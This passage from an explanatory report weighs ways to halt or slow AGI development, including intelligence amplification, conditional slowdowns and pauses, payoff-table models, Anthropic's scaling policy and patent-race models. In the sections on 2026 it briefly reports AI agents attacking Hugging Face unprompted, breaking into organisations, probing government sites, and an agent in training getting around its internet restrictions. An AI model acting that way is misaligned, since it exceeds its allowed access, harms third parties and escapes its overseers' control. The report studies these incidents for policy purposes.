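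Benson-Tilsen expects HIA to help regulation less than it would help AI research. Explaining the danger takes a lot of work, and politicians need time to absorb it and negotiate, but a lack of brilliant ideas isn't the main obstacle to either. Most of the people involved are also already alive and would not be amplified. He adds that researchers may at some point be able to evade the rules faster than regulators can enforce them, as has happened with tax evasion and pirated media.

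He counters in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that brainpower favours good outcomes because they are harder to achieve. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do afterwards. People trying to build just any AGI can learn from repeated failures, whereas people trying to build a safe one have to succeed the first time, so they need more theory. This is a good reason to think that alignment needs geniuses more than capabilities research does, but it doesn't show that geniuses would choose to work on alignment.

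Benson-Tilsen argues that alignment benefits mostly from extremely clever people, while capabilities research also benefits from people who are only somewhat clever. HIA will presumably be weak before it is strong, so capabilities research might benefit first. With today's embryo selection, a few thousand children gaining five IQ points each would hardly change either field.

### Hurrying to finish first

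Developers would have plenty of warning before a generation of amplified children grew up. Benson-Tilsen fears that Red researchers would speed up their work during that time, expecting amplified people either to replace them as leaders in AI or to find a way to stop them. A government might also pursue AGI more urgently if a rival state was amplifying its citizens and refusing to share the method.

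Zucco worried that states would compete in this way. Dictatorships might impose enhancements on their citizens to become more competitive, and democracies might then have to do the same. Benson-Tilsen replied that a dictatorship could already force its subjects to use IVF and genetic testing, yet as far as he knew none did. He conceded that the temptation would grow as the technology improved. A state that started late would also have a particular reason to choose AGI, because it could buy more chips but couldn't make its children grow up faster.

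Nobody can observe this effect directly, since strong HIA doesn't exist. The nearest thing to evidence is a discussion under Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), which criticises MIRI's early plan to build a safe AGI itself. One commenter doubted that the plan had made anyone hurry, and thought Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, had probably expected MIRI to fail to build anything powerful and so had no reason to race against it.

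MIRI may have sped up the race in another way. According to an account Dai summarised, Shane Legg, another of DeepMind's founders, first heard of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and Yudkowsky later made the introduction to the investor Peter Thiel. If so, Yudkowsky's talks and contacts did more to create a competitor than any fear of losing to MIRI did. This is one commenter's guess about one company, but it makes sense that developers would hurry only to beat a rival they took seriously.

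A developer who expects to have AGI within ten years has little to fear from people who will reach adulthood in thirty years. The pressure to hurry would be greatest if AI progress stalled while the amplified children thrived, which is also when HIA is most likely to arrive in time. A method that worked on adults, such as a brain implant, would give developers less warning and might alarm them more. Benson-Tilsen assumes that HIA would be open to everyone, because restricting it would be impractical and ethically difficult. Sharing the method between countries would remove one reason for governments to hurry, though companies might still fear a ban.

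### Intelligence without strategic judgement

A reader of Benson-Tilsen's second post doubted that cleverer people would be much better at choosing what to work on. Supposing their own IQ was 145, the reader estimated that about 11 million people were cleverer, and said that almost none of them were trying to do anything about existential risk from AI. The reader named the mathematician Terence Tao as one who was not. Ten years earlier, the reader said, one could have assumed that these people had never thought about AI, but that was no longer plausible. The reader concluded that strategic competence, roughly the ability to see which problems matter most and act accordingly, has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. If so, HIA could create more and harder strategic problems without making people much better at dealing with them.

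Benson-Tilsen thought 11 million was too high, and the reader later cut it to several million, but the exact number hardly affects the argument. A bigger weakness is that almost nobody of any intelligence works on AI risk. If 2,000 people did, and half of them had IQs above 145, that would be about one in 11,000 of the 11 million cleverest people, compared with about one in eight million of everyone else. The cleverest people would be hundreds of times more likely to do this work, and the reader would still be right that almost none of them did.

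However, capabilities researchers come from the same group. The commenter on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* thinks that today's geniuses have done more to advance unsafe AI than safe AI, and that more geniuses would probably speed up every kind of research, bringing the world to the same bad end sooner. Supporters of HIA can reply that there is a dangerous middle range, in which people are clever enough to advance AGI but not clever enough to see why they shouldn't, and that HIA would take many people beyond it. The commenter doesn't see this pattern in practice, and describes raw intelligence and good decisions about AI risk as "somewhat orthogonal", or only weakly related.

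In the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen answers that strategic competence resembles several other rare abilities, such as solving deep philosophical problems or organising large groups. They all require intelligence and other traits that nobody has yet identified. A higher IQ lets people who have those traits achieve more. Being very clever and working very hard can partly make up for lacking them, but inefficiently. He guesses that HIA would still be very valuable, and that it would also be worth learning how to influence the other traits and how to give amplified children a good intellectual environment.

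How much a gain in IQ would raise another ability depends on how strongly the two are correlated. Suppose an ability follows a bell curve and one person in a thousand currently has enough of it to matter. If ordinary people gained 50 IQ points, their average level of the ability would rise by 3.33 standard deviations times the ability's correlation with IQ.

| Correlation of the ability with IQ | Amplified people per thousand with enough of it |
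|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 77 |
| 0.7 | 225 |

If strategic competence had a 0.3 correlation with IQ and talent for AI research had a 0.7 correlation, HIA would make good strategists 18 times as common and talented AI researchers 225 times as common. These correlations are only illustrative, and the calculation assumes that raising someone's IQ would improve their other abilities as much as natural differences in IQ would suggest, which it might not.

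In the same discussion, a reader called the state of strategic competence after HIA "probably my most salient crux", meaning a point that might change the reader's mind about HIA. Benson-Tilsen thought it a good question and was still working out his answer. In his comments on *New cause area*, he says he has become pessimistic about solving alignment and is unsure whether amplified people would do more good by solving it or by finding another way to make the world safe. The second option would depend heavily on strategic competence, so the reader's question bears on his own hopes for HIA.

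Amplified people with excellent judgement might also lack the power to use it. *The mistake of conflating intelligence*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, points out that physicists do not run the world, and argues that power depends more on authority and trust than on intelligence. The commenter under Dai's post similarly expects that a few thousand new geniuses would not run governments or AI companies, because the cleverest people don't run them now. Benson-Tilsen's argument about morale avoids part of this difficulty, since it only requires researchers to respect the amplified people's opinion.

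The same commenter was somewhat more sympathetic to selecting embryos for personality as well as intelligence. But the science doesn't exist yet, and the commenter later added that parents would have no special reason to choose children who would help reduce the risk.

### Muehlhauser's analysis in 2013

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, weighed several of these points in 2013, in what he called a quick sketch. He thought the strongest argument for human intelligence amplification (HIA) was that safe AI might require a large team of people with IQs above 200, whereas people with IQs of 130 to 170 might be able to build unsafe AI with a few more decades of trial and error and plenty of computing power. Amplified people might also be more rational, and so more likely to notice the danger, and they might make AI development depend more on the designers' understanding and less on hardware.

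He found none of these very persuasive. He thought that people with IQs of 130 to 170 could probably work out how to build safe AI in 50 to 150 years, if they worked on the right problems and nobody was racing them to build unsafe AI. He was not confident that rationality and philosophical skill keep rising with IQ above about 140. He agreed that designers' understanding would matter more, but doubted that this would change the outcome.

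The main argument against HIA was that people would adopt it widely, which would speed up economic growth and science in general. Muehlhauser regretfully leaned towards the view that slower growth improves the world's chance of getting safe AI. He considered keeping HIA secret so that only safety researchers could use it, but thought this would be very hard. Some of his colleagues at MIRI, including Yudkowsky, disagreed with parts of his analysis.

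His worry about growth now applies mainly if something else has already delayed AGI, because otherwise AGI will probably arrive before amplified adults can affect the economy. Under a ban, for example, faster growth would make the ban easier to break by making computing cheaper, but it would also give governments more money for enforcement. Muehlhauser's analysis doesn't settle which effect would be larger.

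### The technological completion conjecture

A more general argument is that no alternative could stop AGI, because people eventually build whatever they can. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom calls his careful version of this the technological completion conjecture. Roughly, if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. If AGI is possible, the conjecture seems to imply that somebody will eventually build it.

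The conjecture doesn't show that anyone will keep trying, because continued effort is one of its conditions. If that condition means that people keep working on AGI in particular, the conjecture assumes what is in dispute. If it means only that science in general continues, the conjecture makes the stronger claim that, even if everyone gave up AGI research, work in other fields would eventually make AGI so easy to build that somebody would do it. This is plausible over a long enough period, since neuroscience and cheaper computers might both help, and Blue research is hard to detect. But it needs its own evidence, such as a history of technologies that people abandoned and later took up again.

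The conjecture also sets no date, so it is consistent with a ban that delays AGI for 200 years, which would give amplified people time to solve alignment. It concerns capabilities, which people can sometimes obtain in more than one way. If society wants cures for diseases, amplified biologists might supply them without AGI. But they could not supply a mind that its owner can copy a million times, so anyone who wanted that would still have a reason to build AGI.

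Some people at MIRI had discussed building a limited AI that would end the race with a single drastic act. The standard example was destroying the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. In a comment under *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Dai objects that everyone would build new chips and the race would restart the next day. His objection is convincing if people still want AGI as much as before. HIA is supposed to make them want it less, so the objection has less force against HIA if it would really have that effect.

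### The reversal test

Benson-Tilsen's shortest reply to all these arguments is the reversal test, which Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2006 as a check for bias towards the status quo. Someone who thinks that increasing a quantity would be bad should ask whether decreasing it would be good. If they think it wouldn't, they are claiming that the present level is about the best possible, and they should explain why. Benson-Tilsen doubts that making humanity less intelligent would reduce existential risk, and finds it implausible that the present level of intelligence happens to be the safest. He concludes that increasing it would probably reduce the risk, though he says in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that this is "not actually a proof of course".

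One could reply that a less clever humanity would indeed be safer from AGI, because it would take longer to build it. Muehlhauser's preference for slower growth points toward this view. Someone who holds it isn't claiming that the present level of intelligence is best, so the test doesn't count against them. They would still have to consider whether a less clever humanity would also be worse at noticing the danger and agreeing to stop.

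The test also treats intelligence as one quantity, whereas HIA might raise IQ without raising wisdom. Benson-Tilsen imagines a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. This would be disastrous, but there would be little to fear if the child also gained an adult's self-control. A critic can therefore think more intelligence would be good if wisdom rose with it, and still oppose a method that raises only IQ.

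Benson-Tilsen himself offers an answer to the test in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. Laws, schools and customs have adapted to people as they are now. A sudden change in intelligence in either direction could disrupt them, along with whatever ability society has to control dangerous technologies. The present level might then be the safest simply because society is used to it. This objection is strongest against a fast change. If reprogenetics spread over several generations, institutions would have more time to adjust, but AGI would also be more likely to arrive first.

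## The case that developers stop only if their rivals stop too

A developer could accept every warning about AGI and still keep pursuing it because it expects its rivals to build it anyway. People who see this as the main obstacle care less about who reaches AGI first than about whether the same limits apply to everyone. They usually propose a conditional stop, a commitment to stop or slow down only if rivals do too. Some of them want AI development to slow down, some want governments to be able to pause it, and others want a ban.

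### Slowing, pausing and banning

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that AI company employees published on 28 July 2026, asks the US government to help build the tools for a coordinated slowdown, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The letter does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes, only for the ability to brake if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, but it did not oblige them to do anything.

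Amodei (2026), who had signed the letter, went further in September. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. One reason was that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and this had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had attacked Hugging Face, an online hub for AI development, without being asked to. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

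He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some agreements of this kind are legally difficult.
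3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei added that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November he proposed writing some of the limits into law. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, and the government could block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough*.

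The day before Amodei's September essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Altman had told OpenAI's staff the company was open to slowing down but that he worried competitors would not want to coordinate, according to Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat*. Altman was warmer in public, writing, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He promised that OpenAI would also take in outside evaluators, but he did not promise to slow down by any particular amount. Elon Musk, who runs a competing developer, supported Amodei too, but said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step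 Plan*.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. They call for an international treaty to stop the work everywhere, with monitoring of the chips needed to train such a system and, as a last resort, the use of force against a data centre that broke the rules. They need every country to comply because they think a single developer who carried on could kill everybody, whereas Altman worries that a competitor who carried on would get ahead of OpenAI.

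Others have called for a ban that could end. More than 50,000 people signed a statement by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. They wanted it to last until scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently in the United States. The bill would bind American companies, but their foreign rivals could continue.

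### Two payoff tables

A simple model shows why a developer might want everyone to stop but still refuse to stop first. Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to stop or race without knowing what the other will do. Each gets 4 if both stop, 2 if both race, and 0 if it stops alone. The numbers represent how good the developer thinks each outcome is, counting profit, prestige, safety and anything else it cares about.

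The outcome then depends on a developer's payoff from racing while the other stops. Suppose first that this payoff is 3. Each cell lists A's payoff, then B's.

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose A thinks B will stop with probability *q*. A's average payoff is then 4*q* from stopping and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*, from racing, so stopping is better if *q* is more than two thirds. Both developers like stopping together best, but if each thinks the other is only 60 per cent likely to stop, both will race.

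Now suppose that racing alone pays 5.

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing now gives A an average of 2 + 3*q*, which is more than 4*q* for any possible *q*, so A should race even if it is certain that B will stop. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each, although they could have had 4 each if both had stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the term for the AI companies' situation.

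A developer's beliefs about danger and profit determine which table describes its situation. Suppose racing alone is worth 6 if all goes well and −4 if it ends in disaster. A developer that puts the chance of disaster at 10 per cent values racing alone at 5, and one that puts it at 30 per cent values it at 3. At 20 per cent, racing alone is worth 4, the same as stopping together. A developer that expects smaller profits from winning would reach that point at a lower risk. These figures are illustrative, and they leave the other payoffs unchanged, which is unrealistic if the danger is very great.

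Neither table covers a developer who thinks AGI would kill everyone no matter who built it. Such a developer has nothing to lose by stopping alone, because a rival's AGI would be no worse than its own. Amodei seems to accept this, since he writes in his November essay that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Stopping only if rivals do appeals mainly to developers who think AGI is dangerous enough to slow down for, but safer in their own hands than in a rival's.

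The remedy also differs between the two tables. In the first, A only needs good evidence that B will stop, which Amodei's outside evaluators could provide. In the second, that evidence would not be enough, because A would take advantage of B by racing. A law could help by penalizing anyone who raced. With a penalty slightly greater than 2, A would get less than 3 from racing alone and less than 0 from racing alongside B, so stopping would be its best choice whatever B did.

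Evidence can be enough in the second table if the developers choose repeatedly. Suppose B stops but will start again as soon as it notices A racing. A then gets 5 until B notices and 2 afterwards, so A gets less from racing than from stopping if B notices within the first two thirds of the period. But this threat fails if A can win outright before B catches up, which people who expect runaway self-improvement believe is possible.

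### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic has written this reasoning into its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models, first published in 2023. Earlier versions promised safeguards strong enough to keep those risks acceptable, whether or not other developers did the same. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, abandoned that approach.

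Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the responsible ones could no longer do safety research. Anthropic admits that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to the industry-wide recommendations. It has made further commitments that apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too.

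Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This differs from requiring rivals to stop, because a company that is six months ahead can stop for three months and still be in front even if everyone else carries on. In terms of the payoff tables, a leader loses much less by stopping alone than a company that is level with its rivals.

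Anthropic (2026) gave some practical reasons for the change when it announced the new version. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. But it found that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one, and that the US government was paying more attention to competitiveness than to safety. Some of the safeguards planned for later models might also have been impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that the highest level of security against theft was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

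GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* mentions another reason, which is that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting that its models had become dangerous, because admitting it could trigger a pause. This is a real defect in a promise to stop alone, but a policy that depends on competitors has a similar one, since Anthropic has to judge for itself how large its lead is and whether its rivals are being careful enough.

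One of the policy's most serious thresholds is an AI that could fit two years' worth of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. For that level, Anthropic's own plan lists ambitious security projects, complete records of its AI development, and tests of its models' behaviour, but not a halt. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Anthropic had said it met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, and that it then delayed one model.

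### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused on their own more than once in 2026, for limited periods. They would not have done so if developers stopped only when their rivals did.

OpenAI's first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training and was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on models it was preparing for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship, on 3 September.

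OpenAI's second pause was broader than its first. On 20 September, an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused other training, testing and operation of its most capable models wherever they could use tools. The Associated Press connected the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. It released another flagship model in November, but that doesn't show when the paused training resumed.

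At the end of August, Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests of its models and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

Anthropic's later delay postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had caused the delay. He was ready to extend it if progress was unsatisfactory, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The delay was still in effect in early December. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving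 later models.

Constantin reports that Anthropic had also held back general releases of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse, and that some launches were delayed. Anthropic still released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), from the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

Neither company said that a rival had to pause first, and none of the reasons they gave concerned a rival's lead. Amodei mentioned the race only to show how much ground the delay would lose, since American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If the gap is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. So developers can stop alone for a few weeks when they are worried about their own systems, even if they lose some ground to rivals.

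These pauses are much weaker evidence about whether a developer would give up AGI alone. Each was temporary or partial, and each served the company's own interests, because a developer whose agents attack other companies may face lawsuits and new laws. Anthropic may also have been far enough ahead to delay. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) described Anthropic in September as winning the race and beating OpenAI at its own game. If he was right, Anthropic's delay fits a policy of pausing only when ahead. OpenAI's pauses fit that policy less well, because it stopped some of its most important work while its main competitor was doing better.

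A six-week pause also slows development only a little and doesn't end the race. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. At that rate, even if Anthropic made no progress for six weeks of a year, it would still make as much progress that year as it would have made in about 1.7 years at the old rate.

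### Checking that rivals have stopped

A conditional stop depends on evidence that others are keeping to it, and product releases are poor evidence. METR found that Anthropic's acceleration came from models the company had not released. If developers followed Musk's suggestion and withheld new capabilities from the public, rivals would know even less about each other's work.

Amodei proposes putting evaluators inside the companies, as some bank regulators put supervisors inside banks. METR's investigation of Anthropic was separate from that proposal, but it shows that outsiders can learn a great deal and that competition limits what they can share. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could have helped other developers go faster. METR could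 still publish its main conclusions. In a response reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Evaluators could avoid some of this problem by reporting only whether a company had kept its promises. Rivals would then have to trust the evaluators, which is easier for two companies in California than for the United States and China. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the two governments use their talks on AI to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. A ban might be easier to check than a slowdown, because it is easier to confirm that a data centre is switched off than that it is training models at the permitted speed. Neither kind of inspection would detect much Blue research, which needs no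 data centre.

### Governments that refuse

Amodei's second and third steps need governments, and the two most important ones, the United States and China, did not welcome his essay. President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. That suspicion has some basis, because although Amodei wants to coordinate with China, he also wants to deny it advanced chips and says a slowdown must not let it overtake the United States.

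Supporters can reply that governments change their minds, and that the two countries agreed in September to hold talks on AI (discussed in a later section). Supporters can also start without China. The New York legislator and other state lawmakers behind three AI safety laws wrote in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They addressed their appeal to the companies.

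However, American companies could slow down together only as far as their lead over China allowed. If they used up that lead of a few months, they would have to speed up again or let China overtake them. Amodei says an extra year or two before models become critically capable would greatly reduce the risk. To gain that much time, American companies would need either China to slow down too or export controls to widen their lead considerably.

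### An excuse never to stop

If every developer promises to stop once the others do, all of them can keep the promise while racing. The payoff tables show the same problem. In the first, both developers racing is a stable outcome because neither gains by being the only one to stop. A company can also benefit from calling for a slowdown that it doesn't expect to happen. Karpf pointed out that Amodei published his essay while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf also argued that the industry should not be left to regulate itself.

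The danger is greatest when the promise is vague, as most of those made in 2026 were. "Pacing" has no agreed speed, so nobody can say when a company has broken its word. A better promise would specify what triggers the stop, which developers have to join, who checks, and when work may resume. *Coordinated Pausing*, a scheme for frontier developers that predates the present dispute, linked joint pauses to tests for dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey in which 93 per cent of 51 experts agreed that AGI developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's 2018 stop-and-assist clause, discussed in a later section, was another early attempt to say in advance when a developer would give way.

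The companies can answer that they paused alone in 2026, so they have not always used the condition that rivals stop too as an excuse. But no developer has yet had to choose between a long pause and losing its place in the race. One can reasonably believe Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if it thought AI could not be built safely, and still doubt that a company with shareholders and a product to sell would readily reach that conclusion.

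### Whether everyone needs to slow down

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. On this view, each company can hold back whatever it considers unsafe without waiting for the others. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic partly support him. But a company that judges only its own models cannot control a less careful competitor, and it has less reason to worry about harm that would fall mostly on other people.

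Amodei is more hopeful about what one company can do. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a developer shows that a safety practice is workable, and competitors adopt it to attract staff and customers. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies then nearly always become more interested in those practices. The payoff tables leave out this effect because in them A's choice has no influence on B's.

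There is some evidence for this view. Within months of Anthropic's first scaling policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and Altman promised to bring in outside evaluators soon after Amodei did. These measures let a company keep training more capable models, so they are much easier to copy than a halt. Constantin notes that the day before Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in the abilities of its model Gemini.

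## When a competitor that has fallen behind gives up: models of races

A developer that is far behind may stop even if none of its rivals do, because it no longer expects the work to be worthwhile. Since about 1980, economists have studied this decision mostly with models of patent races, in which firms try to make the same invention and the first to succeed gets the patent. They call the competitor in front the leader and a trailing competitor the follower. Several researchers have recently built similar models of AI development, except that in these models the prize might cause a disaster for everyone.

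### Why a small lead can end a patent race

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, showed that even a tiny head start can make a follower quit at once. Their simplest model has two firms and makes four assumptions:

- Only the firm that makes the discovery gets anything.
- A firm's chance of making the discovery rises with the time it has already spent on research. Both firms work at the same fixed pace, so the one that started first always has the better chance.
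- One firm working alone would expect a profit, but two firms that both carried on to the end would expect a loss.
- A firm that stops cannot come back, and no firm can bind itself in advance to carry on whatever happens.

Research loses money at first because an inexperienced firm has little chance of success. If both firms continue, each eventually gains enough experience to expect a profit from continuing, even against an active rival. The leader reaches this point first and will then certainly stay. The follower would still lose money by staying, so it should quit. Both firms can foresee this from the start, so the follower, which cannot outlast the leader, should quit immediately to save its money.

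In this model, the follower has no hope of becoming the favourite, which economists call leapfrogging. Without that hope it quits, even if its chance of making the discovery is almost as good as the leader's.

Leapfrogging becomes possible if research has stages. Suppose firms must find a basic idea before they can develop a product. A follower might find the idea first by luck, and the original leader might then quit. Depending on the costs and the odds, the follower may leave at the start, race for a limited time, or stay until one of them wins.

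Secrecy can also make leapfrogging possible. In another version of the model, each firm can advance one or two steps per period, and sees its rival's progress only after the period ends. Two steps cost more than twice as much as one, so a firm without a rival would take one at a time. A follower one step behind might therefore catch up by taking two steps while the leader takes one to save money. A follower two or more steps behind can't catch up before the leader notices, so it drops out.

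For example, suppose the patent is worth 1,000, taking one step costs 40 and sprinting two steps costs 100. The leader is one step from the finish and the follower is two. If the leader always took a single step, the follower would sprint and have an even chance of winning the patent. If the leader always sprinted, the follower would quit, and the leader would be wasting money by sprinting. Each firm therefore has to be unpredictable. With these figures, the follower quits 88 per cent of the time and sprints otherwise, while the leader sprints 80 per cent of the time.

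The sooner a follower sees its rival's progress, the smaller the lead that makes it give up, and with no delay it gives up if the rival has any lead at all.

A more valuable patent makes firms that are level compete at full speed for longer, but it does not bring back a follower that is two steps behind. In the simplest model, however, if the prize is large enough, both firms expect to profit from racing to the end, so neither quits. This makes it seriously difficult to apply the finding that followers give up to AGI, since many developers and investors expect AGI to be worth far more than it costs to build.

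Even when the follower quits, the leader continues and makes the discovery. In the version with steps, the leader slows to the cheaper pace once it is alone. So if the follower quit, that would end the race between the two firms and might delay AGI, but would not prevent it.

### How effort changes with the gap

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, reached a similar result for two players competing for a prize they cannot share. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and otherwise competition affects it only in the first stage. Who wins depends partly on how much each player values the prize, how patient it is, and how efficiently it makes progress. A developer that is slightly behind but wants AGI much more than its rival might therefore not be the one to quit.

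In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) studied races in which progress depends partly on luck. In their main model, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap between them narrows.

Players put in the most effort when they are level, because a single success then makes one of them the favourite. When one is far ahead, another success changes little for either. The leader also has more at stake, since a setback would return it to a contest between equals that demands great effort, while catching up would only bring the follower into that contest.

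People behave roughly this way in the laboratory. Kassab and Xie (2025) paired volunteers anonymously in simulated patent races and varied who started ahead. On average, players invested most when they were level, less when they were ahead and least when they were behind. This is some evidence that people who fall behind try less hard, though the volunteers had no staff, investors or government urging them to continue.

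### A worked example of quitting

The patent-race models mostly assume that the loser gets nothing. But a company that reached AGI second might still sell it, and the value of finishing second can be enough to keep a follower in the race.

Suppose that first place is worth 1,000, a follower has a 5 per cent chance of overtaking the leader, and continuing costs 100. Quitting is worth nothing. If second place is also worth nothing, continuing is worth 50 (5 per cent of 1,000) minus 100, or −50, so the follower quits. If second place is worth 200, the follower also has a 95 per cent chance of getting that, which adds 190 and makes continuing worth 140, so the follower stays.

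The example can also include a disaster in which the follower would lose 10,000. The follower's decision depends on how much continuing would raise the chance of disaster, because quitting would not remove the danger from other developers. If continuing raises that chance by 2 percentage points, the follower's expected loss rises by 200 and it quits. If other developers will race anyway and the follower adds only 0.2 points, its expected loss rises by 20 and it stays.

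| Second-place value | Risk added by continuing | Value of continuing | Follower's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −50 | quit |
| 200 | none | +140 | stay |
| 200 | 2 points | −60 | quit |
| 200 | 0.2 points | +120 | stay |

These figures are illustrative. With no disaster risk, the follower would stay in the race if second place was worth more than about 53. If second place was worth 200, the follower would stay until its own contribution to the risk reached 1.4 points.

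The example also shows how followers can all end up worse off even though each gains by continuing. Suppose ten followers each add 0.2 points of risk. For each of them, continuing is worth 120 more than quitting, whatever the other nine decide, so all ten continue. Together they add 2 points of risk, which lowers each one's payoff by 200 and leaves each with −60. As in the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, they would all have done better if they had all quit.

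The prize for second place keeps the follower in the race only if the follower has to keep working to get it. Suppose instead that the 200 for second place comes from cheaper medicines and faster growth that reach everyone once the winner has AGI. The follower would then get 200 by quitting and 140 by continuing, so it should quit. A company hoping to sell its own AGI therefore has more reason to continue than a country hoping to share in the benefits of somebody else's.

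### Races in which the winner might cause a disaster

The best-known early model of an AI race is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In it, several teams try to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer safety precautions. The risk of disaster tends to rise with the number of teams and with their enmity, meaning how much worse it is for a team if a rival wins. It also rises when teams know more about each other's progress.

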